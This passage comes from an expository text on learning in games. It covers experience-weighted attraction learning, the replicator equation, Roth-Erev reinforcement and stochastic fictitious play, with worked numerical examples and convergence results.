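By the definition of expected payoff one round earlier, the expression that φ multiplies is N(t − 1)E_k(t − 1). Therefore

E_k(t) = [φN(t − 1)E_k(t − 1) + π(k, L)] / N(t)

If Column plays R, the same steps give the same equation with π(k, R) at the end. This is the EWA update with δ = 1, in which every action receives its full payoff against what the opponent did. If attractions and expected payoffs are equal before the first round, they stay equal in every later round, and EWA with the logit rule is then stochastic fictitious play. The argument works for any number of actions because an expected payoff is an average of payoffs. Row can average the opponent's past actions and work out what U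 would earn against that average, or average what U would have earned in each past round, and get the same answer.

A numerical example confirms this. Let φ = 0.5, and let Row begin with a count of 1 for each of Column's actions, so that N(0) = 2 and she expects 2.5 from U. Column plays L. The counts become 1.5 and 0.5, her belief that Column will play L rises to 0.75, and U's expected payoff becomes 1 + 3 × 0.75 = 3.25. The EWA update gives the same value, (0.5 × 2 × 2.5 + 4)/2 = 3.25.

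The equivalence requires initial attractions that match some belief. If Row starts with attractions of 2 for both actions, no belief about Column's play would produce them, because U and D have equal expected payoffs only when both are worth 1.75. The effect of such a start fades with experience. With φ = 1 and N(0) = 1, the initial attractions carry a tenth of the weight after nine rounds.

It also requires the game to stay the same. Suppose the experimenter announces after 20 rounds that U will now pay 10 against L. A player who believes that L has probability 1/2 can immediately recalculate her expected payoff from U, which rises from 2.5 to 5.5. A player who has stored only attractions cannot do this and must learn the new value by playing. An experiment that changed payoffs halfway through could therefore distinguish these two players, which the standard design cannot do.

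Other parameter values give other familiar rules. With δ = 1 and φ = ρ = 0, the player responds only to her opponent's last action, a process economists call Cournot dynamics. With δ = 0, ρ = 0 and N(0) = 1, the experience weight stays at 1, and the update becomes cumulative reinforcement, in which A_k(t) = φA_k(t − 1) plus the realised payoff if the player took action k. If φ = 1, scores change exactly as they do in the basic Roth-Erev model, but the logit rule turns them into different choice probabilities. Replacing the logit rule with the ratio rule would give the basic Roth-Erev model itself. Even with that replacement, EWA would not include Erev and Roth's three-parameter version, where an action the player did not take receives a share of the payoff from the action she did take.

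### When players can't see what they missed

In the ultimatum game, a proposer learns only some of what her other demands would have earned. If she demands 7 out of 10 and the responder refuses, she can infer that demands of 8 and 9 would have failed too, but a demand of 6 might have earned 6 or nothing. If the responder accepts 7, she knows that a demand of 6 would have earned 6, but not whether the responder would have accepted 8 or 9.

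Camerer and colleagues suggest two substitutes for the missing payoff. The player can average the possible values, which would credit the demand of 6 with 3δ after the refusal. She can also use a rule based on history, such as what that demand earned the last time she tried it. After the responder accepts 7, however, a simple average assigns a higher payoff to a demand of 9 (4.5) than to a demand of 8 (4), although the responder is more likely to refuse 9. The rule based on history gives no value for a demand she has never made.

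Players may also have a rough idea of which way to move. In Selten and Stöcker's 1986 theory of direction learning, people shift towards the action that would have been best last time. Camerer and colleagues argue that EWA can produce similar behaviour if a player believes that payoffs rise steadily between her own choice and the best response, and reinforces actions close to her own more strongly than distant ones. Players may also guess at foregone payoffs by copying a similar player who has done well, though Camerer and colleagues doubt that this fully explains how people learn from one another. In each case the modeller must assume what players guess, so a model could predict poorly because that assumption is wrong, even if the learning rule is right.

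### Self-tuning EWA

The full EWA model has five parameters (δ, φ, ρ, N(0) and β) as well as the initial attractions. Camerer and colleagues plotted estimates from 20 datasets. The points were scattered, although many from games with mixed equilibria were close to a form of reinforcement that averages payoffs. A modeller predicting behaviour in a new game would therefore not know which values to use.

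Their solution, self-tuning EWA, replaces most of the parameters with functions of what the player has seen. Only β remains to be estimated. The most important function sets φ according to how surprising the opponent's latest choice was. For each of the opponent's actions, the modeller takes the share of all rounds in which the opponent has played it and subtracts 1 if the opponent played it in the latest round, or 0 if not. The surprise index S is the sum of the squares of these differences, and

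φ = 1 − S/2

If the opponent always makes the same choice, S = 0 and φ = 1, so the player keeps all her past experience. If he has played L nine times and then plays R, the shares of L and R are 0.9 and 0.1, and S = 0.9² + 0.9² = 1.62. φ then falls to 0.19, and she discards most of what she had learned. The same switch in round 2 would lower φ only to 0.75, because one earlier choice is weak evidence of a habit. A further adjustment, which fades as the game goes on, pulls φ towards 0.5 so that players respond quickly in the early rounds.

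In a game with only mixed equilibria, players should expect actions to vary, so the modeller compares the whole history with the last W rounds, where W is the smallest number of actions that a player uses in equilibrium. In the game with U and D, W is 2. After nine rounds of L and one of R, L and R each have a share of 0.5 in the last two rounds, so S is 0.32 and φ is 0.84. The weight on foregone payoffs, δ, is φ/W, or 0.42. When the opponent's behaviour changes suddenly, δ falls along with φ and the player relies more on her own realised payoffs. Camerer and colleagues compare this to an animal freezing when it senses danger. They replace ρ with a measure of how unequally the player has divided her choices among her actions. The more she has concentrated on a few actions, the more her attractions accumulate instead of averaging.

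In this version, φ and δ both approach 1 if an opponent settles down in a game with a pure equilibrium. If attractions are averages, the model then becomes fictitious play. The version published in *Self-tuning experience weighted attraction learning in games* (Ho, Camerer and Chong, 2007) can move in the opposite direction, from weighted fictitious play to averaging reinforcement, as players learn to ignore foregone payoffs that are worse than what they earned. The two versions disagree about what an experienced player attends to, but both imply that once she is playing a best response to a steady opponent, she will keep playing it, so her choices at that stage are poor evidence for either.

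### Has EWA unified the two theories?

*Experience-Weighted Attraction Learning in Games: A Unifying Approach* (Camerer and Ho, 1997) is the working paper that introduced the model. The equivalence supports part of the claim in its subtitle. Economists had treated reinforcement and belief learning as fundamentally different, but the proof shows that their predictions differ only because of how much weight foregone payoffs get and whether payoffs are added up or averaged.

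But including two theories in one formula is easy. A modeller could predict each choice by averaging the probabilities from a reinforcement model and a belief model, and estimate the weight on each model. The combined model would contain both as special cases, so it would fit the same data at least as well as either, but it would explain nothing new about learning. EWA with δ = 0.5 comes close to such an average. In the table, every probability in the δ = 0.5 column is, to within rounding, halfway between the probabilities for δ = 0 and δ = 1.

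A group in which half the people ignore foregone payoffs and half weigh them fully would look, after one round, like a group of people who all give them half weight. The two groups would diverge later, because people in the mixed group would keep weighing foregone payoffs differently. Camerer and colleagues cite a finding by Wilcox that such differences between people lower the estimate of δ, the weight on foregone payoffs, in games with mixed equilibria. Camerer and Ho's estimates of δ were generally around 0.5, but an average of that size doesn't by itself show that any individual combines the two kinds of learning.

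Self-tuning EWA only partly answers the complaint about free parameters. In the graduate course notes *14.127 Lecture 7*, Gabaix (2004) grants that an early version has only one parameter but objects that it "still looks like data fitting". The functions for φ and δ came from a search over possible formulas, which can overfit just as estimating a parameter can. To address this worry, Camerer and colleagues promised at conferences in 2001 to analyse any data other researchers sent them by the end of the year. They received three data sets, and the first they analysed was another beauty contest, where self-tuning EWA again did fairly well but worse than belief learning. This was a mild test because their original seven games already included beauty contests, and they call it only a small piece of evidence.

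The case for unification would be stronger with psychological evidence. Camerer and colleagues propose that people have a fast, automatic process that reinforces what they did and a slower, deliberate one in which they consider whether another choice would have been better, with δ measuring the strength of the second. They suggest that δ = 0 may describe people under time pressure. If hurrying subjects lowered δ without changing the other parameters, δ would correspond to something in the players' minds, which isn't required for one model to contain the others as special cases.

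Reinforcement and EWA may also both respond too weakly when an opponent departs from equilibrium, whatever the value of δ. In *Learning about Learning in Games through Experimental Control of Strategic Interdependence*, Shachat and Swarthout (2008) estimated both models from people playing each other in two games with mixed equilibria, then had new subjects play against computers that followed the estimated rules. When a person departed from equilibrium, the programs shifted very consistently towards the best response, but too weakly to earn significantly more than human players in the same role. In two of the six conditions, the humans earned significantly more. In other experiments, people often missed small departures from equilibrium by a computer opponent, but exploited large ones decisively once they noticed them. Shachat and Swarthout attribute the programs' weak response to long memories,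 which give each new round little influence, and to choice rules that make a clearly better action only slightly more likely to be chosen.

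## How does individual learning lead to replicator dynamics?

Cross's rule, Roth-Erev learning and hypothetical reinforcement differ in what a player must know and in how she turns experience into choices. On average, though, all three change her choice probabilities in nearly the same way. Biologists had already used the equation for this average change to describe how types of organism spread through a population.

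### The replicator equation

Suppose a population contains n_k organisms of type k, and each of them reproduces at the rate u_k. The number n_k then grows at the rate n_k u_k, and the type's share of the population, x_k, changes at the rate

dx_k/dt = x_k(u_k − ū)

where ū = Σ x_j u_j is the average rate across the population. A type grows if it does better than average. A rare type grows slowly even if it does very well, because few of its members are there to reproduce, and a type that is absent stays absent.

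*Why Learning Doesn't Add Up* credits the replicator equation to a 1978 paper by Taylor and Jonker, and notes that Schlag later derived it from imitation. Suppose people occasionally compare payoffs with a random member of the population and copy anyone who earned more, with a probability proportional to the difference. If a share x of the population plays U and the rest play D, U players and D players meet in proportion to x(1 − x). The share playing U therefore changes in proportion to x(1 − x)(u_U − u_D), which is the replicator equation for two actions with payoffs u_U and u_D.

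In a learning model, the shares are one person's choice probabilities and the rates are her expected payoffs. Each player has her own equation, in which the payoffs depend on what the other player is doing. In Row and Column's game, let x now be the probability that Row plays U and y the probability that Column plays L. U then pays Row 4y − 1 more than D on average, and L pays Column 1 − 2x more than R. The replicator equations are

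dx/dt = x(1 − x)(4y − 1)

dy/dt = y(1 − y)(1 − 2x)

The values of x and y stay constant at the mixed equilibrium, where x = 1/2 and y = 1/4. They also stay constant at the four pure combinations of actions, because a player who never uses an action cannot start to use it, but none of these combinations is an equilibrium.

### Three routes to the same equation

Under Cross's rule with step size α, Row raises x by αu_U(1 − x) if she plays U, which happens with probability x. If she plays D, she lowers x by αu_D x. Her expected motion, the average change in x over everything that might happen in the next round, is

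x · αu_U(1 − x) − (1 − x) · αu_D x = αx(1 − x)(u_U − u_D)

This is exactly α times the right-hand side of the replicator equation. Börgers and Sarin extended the result from average to actual play by letting the steps shrink. If α falls by a factor of 100, the player needs 100 times as many rounds to move the same distance on average. The random movements over those rounds largely cancel, and their typical total falls by a factor of ten. In the limit, the player follows the replicator path with certainty over any fixed stretch of time. This result requires certain conditions, and in the working-paper version, Börgers and Sarin found that when they fail, an effect they call probability matching also influences the path.

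When a Roth-Erev player's propensities add up to Q, a payoff of u from U raises x by u(1 − x)/(Q + u), and a payoff of u from D lowers it by ux/(Q + u). If Q is much larger than any payoff, Q + u is close to Q, so the expected change in x is x(u_U − ū)/Q, with step size 1/Q, plus an error of order 1/Q². Hopkins and Posch state this result for games with any number of players and actions.

With full hypothetical reinforcement and the logit choice rule, it is easier to follow the odds. If A_U and A_D are Row's scores, then

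ln(x/(1 − x)) = β(A_U − A_D)

Each round, the left-hand side changes by β times the difference between the two payoffs, or β(u_U − u_D) on average. A small change h in the logarithm of the odds changes x by about x(1 − x)h, so x is expected to change by about βx(1 − x)(u_U − u_D) per round. Mertikopoulos and Sandholm derive the replicator equation from continuous-time versions of all three models, with an extra factor for each player's speed in the Roth-Erev case.

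The table gives the average change in x over one round under each rule when both players choose at random (x = y = 1/2). The step is 1/Q for Roth-Erev learning, β for the logit rule, and α divided by the number that scales down the payoffs for Cross's rule.

| | Step of 0.1 | Step of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Replicator equation | 0.0250 | 0.00250 |
| Cross's rule | 0.0250 | 0.00250 |
| Roth-Erev learning | 0.0149 | 0.00236 |
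| Hypothetical reinforcement with logit | 0.0247 | 0.00250 |

Unlike the other models, Roth-Erev learning deviates from the replicator equation in the first rounds. With Q = 10, a payoff of 4 is divided by 14 and a payoff of 1 by 11, so large payoffs have less influence than in the equation, and Row moves towards U at only 60 per cent of the predicted speed. Once Q reaches 100, the speed is about 6 per cent below the prediction.

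### Where the factor x comes from

All three expected motions are proportional to x, but for different reasons. When a player reinforces only realised payoffs, she credits U only when she plays it, which is in a fraction x of rounds. The propensity of U therefore grows at the rate xu_U. Under hypothetical reinforcement, the score of U grows at the rate u_U however rarely she plays it, and the factor x appears when the logit rule turns scores into probabilities. For example, adding 0.1 to the log odds raises a probability of 0.5 to 0.525, but a probability of 0.01 only to 0.011.

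So the result depends on pairing the right credits with the right choice rule. If a player credits every action with its full payoff but uses the ratio choice rule, no factor x arises, and her probability of U moves towards u_U/(u_U + u_D), so she keeps playing an inferior action in proportion to its payoff. If Row and Column both learned this way, they would settle where Row plays U 61 per cent of the time and Column plays L 46 per cent of the time, well away from the Nash equilibrium. *Reinforcement Learning with Foregone Payoff Information* proves that, under certain conditions, Roth-Erev learning with foregone payoffs converges to a point of this kind, called a quantal response equilibrium, in which players choose better actions more often but not always.

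The opposite mismatch combines realised payoffs with the logit rule, so the factor enters twice and the expected motion becomes βx(1 − x)[xu_U − (1 − x)u_D]. Suppose Column plays L a quarter of the time, so that both of Row's actions have an average payoff of 1.75. Under the replicator equation, x then stays constant, but under this rule Row moves further towards whichever action she already plays more. Cumulative reinforcement in the EWA model has this property when nothing is forgotten.

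Mertikopoulos and Sandholm describe the usual correction, in which the player divides each realised payoff by the probability of the action that earned it. If Row played U with probability 0.2 and received a payoff of 4, she would add 20 to U's score. She would play U in only a fifth of rounds on average, so its score would grow by an average of u_U a round and the replicator equation would hold again. However, the correction makes the scores of rare actions much more erratic.

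Mertikopoulos and Sandholm also study rules other than logit for turning cumulative scores into choice probabilities. In their framework, a player chooses the probabilities that maximise her expected score minus a penalty, and a particular entropy-based penalty gives the logit rule. With a quadratic penalty, she chooses the probabilities closest to her scores. If she has two actions and is using both, x then changes at the rate (u_U − u_D)/2, whatever its current value. The probability of a dominated action, which always pays less than some other action, reaches zero in finite time. Under the replicator equation, that probability shrinks exponentially but never reaches zero, because the factor x slows the decline.

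### Circling the equilibrium

The two equations for Row and Column have no simple solution over time, but a short calculation gives the shape of the path. Dividing the first equation by the second and collecting terms gives

(1 − 2x)/(x(1 − x)) dx = (4y − 1)/(y(1 − y)) dy

The left side is the derivative of ln x + ln(1 − x). The right side equals (−1/y + 3/(1 − y)) dy, which integrates to −ln y − 3 ln(1 − y). So the sum ln x + ln(1 − x) + ln y + 3 ln(1 − y) never changes, and neither does

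H = x(1 − x)y(1 − y)³

H is zero when either player uses only one action, and reaches its single peak, about 0.026, at the mixed equilibrium. H stays constant as the players adjust their strategies, so they circle the equilibrium without converging to it or drifting towards a single action.

Suppose play starts at x = y = 1/2, where H is 1/64. Row first plays U more often, and Column then plays L less often. Row's probability of U peaks at 0.82 as Column's probability of L falls past 0.25. Column's probability of L reaches its minimum of 0.08 when Row's probability of U is back at 1/2. Row's probability of U then falls to 0.18 before both probabilities return to 1/2 and the cycle repeats.

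Although play never settles, its average over a full loop is exactly the equilibrium. The logarithm of Row's odds, ln(x/(1 − x)), changes at the rate 4y − 1 and ends the loop where it began, so 4y − 1 must average zero and y must average 1/4. Similarly, x averages 1/2. Row's average payoff over the loop is 1.75 and Column's is 1.5, just as in equilibrium. An experimenter who reported only overall frequencies could therefore mistake permanent cycling for equilibrium play. Mertikopoulos and Sandholm prove more generally that average play in two-player games approaches the set of Nash equilibria if the differences between the scores of each player's actions stay bounded. This condition always holds in zero-sum games with an equilibrium that uses every action.

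### From average motion to actual play

A real learner makes random choices, so her path only approximates the solution of the equation. Stochastic approximation is the branch of probability theory that describes how good the approximation is. It writes each change in a player's probabilities as

x(n + 1) − x(n) = γ_n f(x(n)) + noise

where γ_n is the step size in round n, f is the right-hand side of the differential equation, and the noise averages zero. The noise is proportional to the step, so its variance is proportional to γ_n². The strongest results apply when the steps add up to infinity but their squares have a finite sum, as they do if γ_n = 1/n. The player can then still travel any distance, while the total effect of the remaining noise shrinks towards zero.

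Roth-Erev learning has steps of this kind, roughly 1/n in round n, because Q grows roughly in proportion to the number of rounds. Ianni (2002), in *Reinforcement Learning and the Power Law of Practice*, used this to bound the chance that learners ever stray from the replicator path. To give all players the same step, Ianni rescaled their propensities without changing the probabilities. The chance that learners stray by more than ε after round n is at most a constant times the sum of the squared steps from that round on, divided by ε². With steps of 1/n, this sum is about 1/n, so making n ten times larger makes the bound about ten times smaller.

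The theorem applies only where neighbouring replicator paths draw together quickly. This happens near a strict Nash equilibrium, where every player would lose by switching to any other action. Learners who start near such an equilibrium, with enough experience to make their steps small, are therefore very likely to stay near it and converge to it. The condition fails in Row and Column's game because neighbouring loops never draw together, so the dynamics never undo a chance movement that shifts the players from one loop to another.

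Cross's rule has a constant step size, so the noise doesn't fade over time. The limit that Börgers and Sarin study holds for a fixed stretch of time as the steps shrink, not for a given step size as play goes on for ever. Ianni explains that players who use Cross's rule eventually settle on a pure strategy with probability one, whatever the game. Row and Column would lock into one of four combinations of actions, even though each gives one of them a reason to switch, whereas under the replicator equation they would circle for ever.

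The approximation can be poor long before then. Near the equilibrium, a loop takes about 10.3 units of time, which is about 1,000 rounds when payoffs are divided by ten and α = 0.1. Over those rounds, chance alone would typically move x by about 0.3. Cutting α to 0.001 would reduce this movement to about 0.03, but a loop would then take about 100,000 rounds.

The logit rule with a constant β has a similar problem. In each round, the expected change in the logarithms of the two players' odds is tangent to the current loop. Because the loop curves inwards, any step along the tangent ends outside it. ln H therefore falls on average in every round, and the players tend to drift towards extreme probabilities.

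### When an action has almost disappeared

Even with shrinking steps, the equation can mispredict learning when a player has almost stopped choosing an action. In the game where each player always earns 2 from U and 1 from D, the replicator equation for each player is dx/dt = x(1 − x), so x, the probability of U, approaches 1 from any starting point except x = 0. Arthur's rule has the same differential equation and steps proportional to 1/n, but its players can get stuck on D when C is below 1, as noted earlier.

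Hopkins and Posch explain why two standard theorems do not rule this out. The first is that a learning process converges to a point if that point attracts every path of the equation, but U does not attract the path that starts, and stays, at x = 0. The second, due to Pemantle, is that random learning never converges to an unstable point. It assumes that noise near the point pushes in every direction, but there is no noise where a player uses only one action. Hopkins and Posch found that proofs in three earlier papers, by Arthur, by Rustichini, and by Laslier and colleagues, were incorrect because they relied on one of these theorems where it did not apply, although the papers' conclusions turned out to be essentially correct.

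Their own proof for Roth-Erev learning uses the fact that a propensity never falls. Let M be the largest payoff, q an action's initial propensity and S the initial sum of propensities. After n rounds, the action's probability x is at least q/(S + nM). These lower bounds add up to infinity, so the player is certain to try the action infinitely often, and its propensity grows without limit. If the action earns more than her current average payoff, 1/x falls on average in each round once the propensity is large enough, so x cannot shrink to zero. Under Arthur's rule, by contrast, the rescaling after a payoff larger than C can reduce the propensities of actions the player did not take.

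Roth-Erev learners who start with positive propensities therefore converge with probability zero to any combination of strategies that is not a Nash equilibrium. Hopkins and Posch show that convergence also has probability zero for equilibria from which small displacements grow exponentially. In a coordination game where both players want to match, such as choosing which side of the road to drive on, the mixed equilibrium is unstable in this sense. Hopkins and Posch prove that in a broad class of such games, play converges with probability one to a pure equilibrium.

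### Does reinforcement learning reach a mixed equilibrium?

Games like Row and Column's, where the only equilibrium is mixed, are harder, and the published results can seem contradictory. Posch (1994), in *Cycling with a Generalized Urn Scheme and a Learning Algorithm*, studied Arthur's rule with C = 1 in two-player games with two actions each. If there is no strict equilibrium, the learners' path may approach the edge of the square of possible probabilities, approach the mixed equilibrium, or cycle around it forever. The probability of cycling forever is positive.

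The proof uses a quantity like H. The average motion doesn't change this quantity and the noise dies away, so it settles at some value. That value is random, with a positive probability of falling in any range between zero and the peak. The players end up following one particular loop. The published version, *Cycling in a stochastic learning algorithm for normal form games* (Posch, 1997), adds that the same rule converges to the set of Nash equilibria when strict equilibria exist.

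Beggs (2005), in *On the Convergence of Reinforcement Learning*, proved that Roth-Erev learners converge to the equilibrium, even if it is mixed, in two-player constant-sum games with two actions each. In a constant-sum game, one player's gain is always the other's loss. In larger two-player constant-sum games, the learners' average payoffs converge to those of the equilibrium.

Both theorems are right, because the two rules have different step sizes: 1/(nC) for both players under Arthur's rule, but 1/Q under Roth-Erev learning. After n rounds at an average payoff of ū, Q is about nū, so a Roth-Erev player's step is about 1/(nū). If we measure time by s = ln n, the long-run motion is

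dx_k/ds = x_k(u_k − ū)/ū

This is the adjusted replicator equation, also named after the biologist John Maynard Smith. It divides each player's rate of adjustment by her own average payoff, so a player who is earning little adjusts faster. Strictly, Q reflects everything she has earned, so it lags behind her current average payoff. Hopkins and Posch account for this lag by tracking n/Q as a separate variable for each player.

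A simple game shows why this matters. Suppose the winner of each round earns 2 and the loser 1, and Row wins if the two players choose the same action. Let x and y be their probabilities of choosing the first action, and let g = 2(x − 1/2)(y − 1/2). Row then earns 1.5 + g on average and Column 1.5 − g. Under the ordinary replicator equation, K = x(1 − x)y(1 − y) stays constant and the players circle the equilibrium at one half each. Under the adjusted equation,

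d(ln K)/ds = 4g²/(2.25 − g²)

which is never negative, so the players spiral inwards towards the peak of K. At any moment, whoever is winning on average is moving away from one half, while the loser is moving towards it. Dividing by average payoffs speeds up the loser and slows down the winner, and this tips the balance towards the equilibrium.

Reinforcement learning therefore does not converge to mixed equilibria under Cross's rule, which locks into pure strategies, or in coordination games, where the mixed equilibrium is unstable. It can also fail to converge to them under Arthur's rule, as Posch showed. Roth-Erev learning does converge to them in the games that Beggs's theorem covers. The theorem does not cover Row and Column's game, because their payoffs add up to 5 in one cell and 3 in the others, and Hopkins and Posch could not extend it to such games. We can make the sum constant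 by doubling Column's payoffs, then adding 1 to them whenever Row plays D and adding 1 to Row's whenever Column plays R. Under the ordinary equation, these changes only make Column adjust twice as fast, so play still circles the same equilibrium, though on loops of a different shape. Under the adjusted equation, the added amounts also change the average payoffs that set each player's speed, so a proof for the constant-sum game does not carry over to the original one.

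None of this long-run behaviour would appear in a laboratory. Under the adjusted equation, a small loop in Row and Column's game adds about 16.6 to ln n, so a loop that begins at round n ends after round 16 million × n. Convergence is even slower. In the game with payoffs of 2 and 1, players who begin at x = 0.7 and y = 0.5 would need more than 10^100 times as many rounds as they had already played to get within 0.1 of the equilibrium and stay there. For an experiment of a few hundred rounds, the useful part of the theory is the expected motion, which gives the current direction and speed of learning.

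### The equation's own long run

Mathematicians have learned more about where the ordinary replicator equation leads in larger games. Dominated actions die out, and so do actions that become dominated once those are gone. A path that starts with every action in use can converge only to a Nash equilibrium, and every strict equilibrium attracts the paths that start close enough to it. Mertikopoulos and Sandholm show that the same results hold for their whole class of learning rules based on cumulative payoffs.

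Biggar and Shames (2025), in *Preference graphs*, describe results that depend only on which cells of the payoff table each player prefers, not on how strongly. In a preference graph, an arrow joins two cells whenever one player can move between them by switching actions, and it points to the cell that player prefers. In Row and Column's game, the arrows run from (U, L) to (U, R), (D, R), (D, L) and back to (U, L). A sink equilibrium is a group of cells where following the arrows can lead from any cell to any other but never out of the group. An attractor of the replicator equation is a region that draws in all nearby paths, and every attractor must contain a sink equilibrium. Here the only sink equilibrium consists of all four cells, so neither the mixed equilibrium nor any single loop can be an attractor.

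A zero-sum game has exactly one attractor, determined by the game's sink equilibrium. When such a game has an equilibrium that uses every action, almost every path returns again and again to points arbitrarily close to where it started. Biggar and Shames credit this result to a 2016 paper by Papadimitriou and Piliouras. The result extends the closed loops of the two-action games to games with many actions, where the paths need not repeat exactly.

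In a game with several strict equilibria, the starting point determines which one the players reach. *Payoff-Based Certificates for Convergence to Pure Nash Equilibria under Replicator Dynamics* (Hirota, 2026) gives a payoff-based test that can guarantee convergence from a particular starting point to a particular strict equilibrium. Under this test, one player's high initial probability of choosing the equilibrium action can make up for the other's low one. In one example, the players can play rock-paper-scissors or choose a fourth action that pays each of them 2 if they both choose it. Column starts out choosing the fourth action 96 per cent of the time and Row only 10 per cent. Column's probability falls at first because Row rarely chooses the fourth action, but the test guarantees that both players converge to always choosing it.

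In coordination games with two actions, Hirota's test can identify every starting point that leads to the chosen equilibrium. With more actions it misses many of them, and in experiments on random games the share it identified fell rapidly as the number of actions grew. If the step size meets certain conditions, the test also works for learners who adjust in separate rounds using cumulative payoffs and the logit rule.

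All these results describe players who each follow a single path. In a large population, learners have different experiences, so their probabilities come to differ. Lahkar and Seymour (2013), in *Reinforcement learning in population games*, show that when everyone uses Cross's rule, the whole distribution of mixed strategies follows a more general equation, with the replicator equation as a special case. If half of the Row players choose U with probability 0.2 and the other half with probability 0.8, the average of x(1 − x) is 0.16, compared with 0.25 if they all chose U with probability 0.5. The group's average probability of choosing U therefore changes at 64 per cent of the speed that the replicator equation gives for a single player with probability 0.5.

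## Why do models with different assumptions predict similar behaviour?

A Roth-Erev learner adds up what she has earned, whereas a player who uses stochastic fictitious play responds to her beliefs about her opponent. Hopkins (2002), in *Two Competing Models of How People Learn in Games*, found that if the Roth-Erev learner sometimes experiments, the expected motion in both models follows the replicator equation plus a perturbation, an extra term that keeps the player from settling completely on one action. In many games the two models therefore lead to the same long-run behaviour.

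### Opposite moves, similar averages

Suppose Row is equally likely to play U or D. She plays D, and Column plays L. A Roth-Erev learner with propensities of 5 and 5 then becomes less likely to play U, although U would have given her a higher payoff.

Suppose she uses stochastic fictitious play instead. Her score for each action is the average payoff it has earned, or would have earned, over all rounds, and she applies the logit rule with β = 1. If her two scores were equal after nine rounds, then after the tenth the score for U is higher by (4 − 1)/10 = 0.3, and her probability of choosing U rises from 0.5 to 0.57.

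Row chose D by chance. A Roth-Erev learner who had played U instead would have become more likely to play U again, so the models contradict each other less than they seem to. The table gives the new probability of U in each case.

| Column plays | Roth-Erev, after U | Roth-Erev, after D | Roth-Erev, average | Stochastic fictitious play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L | 0.643 | 0.455 | 0.549 | 0.574 |
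| R | 0.545 | 0.417 | 0.481 | 0.475 |

Both models move Row towards U when Column plays L and towards D when Column plays R, if we average over Row's own choices. The fictitious player compares the two actions in every round by working out what each would have earned. The Roth-Erev learner makes the same comparison over many rounds, because her random choices give her experience of both actions.

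### Deriving the perturbed equation

With the logit rule, a few lines of algebra give the perturbation. Let a_j be the average payoff that action j earned or would have earned over n rounds. If it would earn π_j in the next round, its score becomes

a_j + (π_j − a_j)/(n + 1)

On average the score therefore changes by (u_j − a_j)/(n + 1), where u_j is the action's current expected payoff. Under the logit rule, small changes in the scores change x_j, the probability of action j, by βx_j times the amount by which a_j rises more than the average score. With ū = Σ x_k u_k and ā = Σ x_k a_k, the expected change in x_j is

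βx_j[(u_j − ū) − (a_j − ā)]/(n + 1)

plus an error of order 1/n². The current probabilities already contain the information in the old scores. Taking logarithms of the logit rule gives ln x_j = βa_j − c, where c is the same for every action, so β(a_j − ā) equals ln x_j − Σ x_k ln x_k. The expected change is therefore

[βx_j(u_j − ū) − x_j(ln x_j − Σ x_k ln x_k)]/(n + 1)

The first term is the replicator equation multiplied by β, and it moves the player towards actions that pay more than average. The second depends only on her current probabilities. It lowers the probability of actions she plays often and raises that of actions she plays rarely. If U and D pay the same and she plays U with probability 0.9, this term lowers that probability by about 0.02 in the tenth round.

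The push comes from averaging. In each round the old scores lose a fraction 1/(n + 1) of their weight, so any lead U has shrinks unless new payoffs renew it. Running totals keep old payoffs at full weight, which is why they led to the replicator equation without a perturbation. The push also appears with running totals if the player gradually forgets them.

Hofbauer and Sandholm (2001), in *Evolution and Learning in Games with Randomly Disturbed Payoffs*, attribute the logit rule's push toward equal use of all actions to an entropy-based penalty, (1/β)Σ x_k ln x_k, which is lowest when the player uses all her actions equally often. They prove that a penalty of this general kind exists for any rule in which a player best responds after random shocks to her payoffs, if the shocks have a smooth enough distribution.

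Selection and the push balance at a quantal response equilibrium, where each x_j is proportional to exp(βu_j). In Row and Column's game with β = 1, Row plays U 66 per cent of the time and Column plays L 42 per cent. With β = 5 the figures are 60 and 27 per cent, and with β = 20 they are 53 and 25 per cent, close to the Nash equilibrium of 50 and 25.

### Experimentation does a similar job

In the three-parameter version of Roth-Erev learning with two actions, the player gives a share ε of each reinforcement to the action she did not take. If x is her probability of playing U, its expected change is approximately

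[x(1 − x)(u_U − u_D) + ε((1 − x)u_D − xu_U)]/Q

where Q is the sum of her propensities and u_U and u_D are the average reinforcements. The first term is again the replicator equation. The second is negative when x is close to 1 and positive when x is close to 0, so it too pushes her away from certainty. Forgetting shrinks all propensities by the same proportion, so it changes only Q.

The two perturbations can have very similar effects. With ε = 0.2, the value that Erev and Roth estimated, Row and Column's game has a rest point where Row plays U 63 per cent of the time and Column plays L about a third of the time. With β = 2, stochastic fictitious play comes to rest where Row plays U 67 per cent of the time and Column again plays L about a third of the time. In both models Row plays U more than half the time, as one might expect from her payoff of 4.

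In other games the effects differ more. Suppose U always pays 2 and D always pays 1. A Roth-Erev learner that subtracts the worst payoff and has ε = 0.2 plays D 20 per cent of the time in the long run, because the model credits D with a fifth of each payoff from U. A logit player with β = 5 ends up playing D only 0.7 per cent of the time. Experimentation also keeps pushing the learner toward D when D is rare, whereas the logit push fades.

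A reinforcement learner can reproduce the logit push exactly if she adds a bonus of −(1/β) ln x_j to her payoff whenever she plays action j. With β = 1, an action she plays a tenth of the time earns a bonus of 2.3, and one she plays nine tenths of the time earns 0.1. With this bonus, her expected motion matches that of stochastic fictitious play except for its speed. Hopkins (1999), an earlier version of the 2002 paper, stated that a suitably perturbed reinforcement model has the same expected motion as fictitious play with the logit rule.

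### Differences in speed and luck

Hopkins concluded that speed is the main identifiable difference between the models, and that stochastic fictitious play is faster. Its payoff term is multiplied by β/(n + 1), whereas in basic Roth-Erev learning the factor is 1/Q. Since Q grows by the average payoff ū in each round, fictitious play is eventually about βū times as fast.

Duffy and Hopkins (2004), in *Learning, Information and Sorting in Market Entry Games*, studied a game with payoffs of about $8 a round. With β = 5, which they treat as typical, fictitious play would move about 40 times as fast as Roth-Erev learning in this game. But in a game with an average payoff of 1.75, fictitious play with β = 0.5 would be slightly slower than Roth-Erev learning. They acknowledge that the claim that fictitious play is faster has been difficult to formalise. Adding a constant to all payoffs also changes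 the relative speed of the two models, because it slows only Roth-Erev learning.

Chance also affects Roth-Erev learning more than fictitious play. In the table above, both learners have a step size of about 0.1. If Column always plays L, the fictitious player's next choice probabilities are certain, but the Roth-Erev learner's still depend on which action she happens to choose. If Column chooses each action with equal probability, the Roth-Erev learner moves towards U by an average of 0.015 a round, with a standard deviation of 0.087. At those rates, her average movement would take about 35 rounds to outweigh the typical effect of chance, compared with about 4 for the fictitious player.

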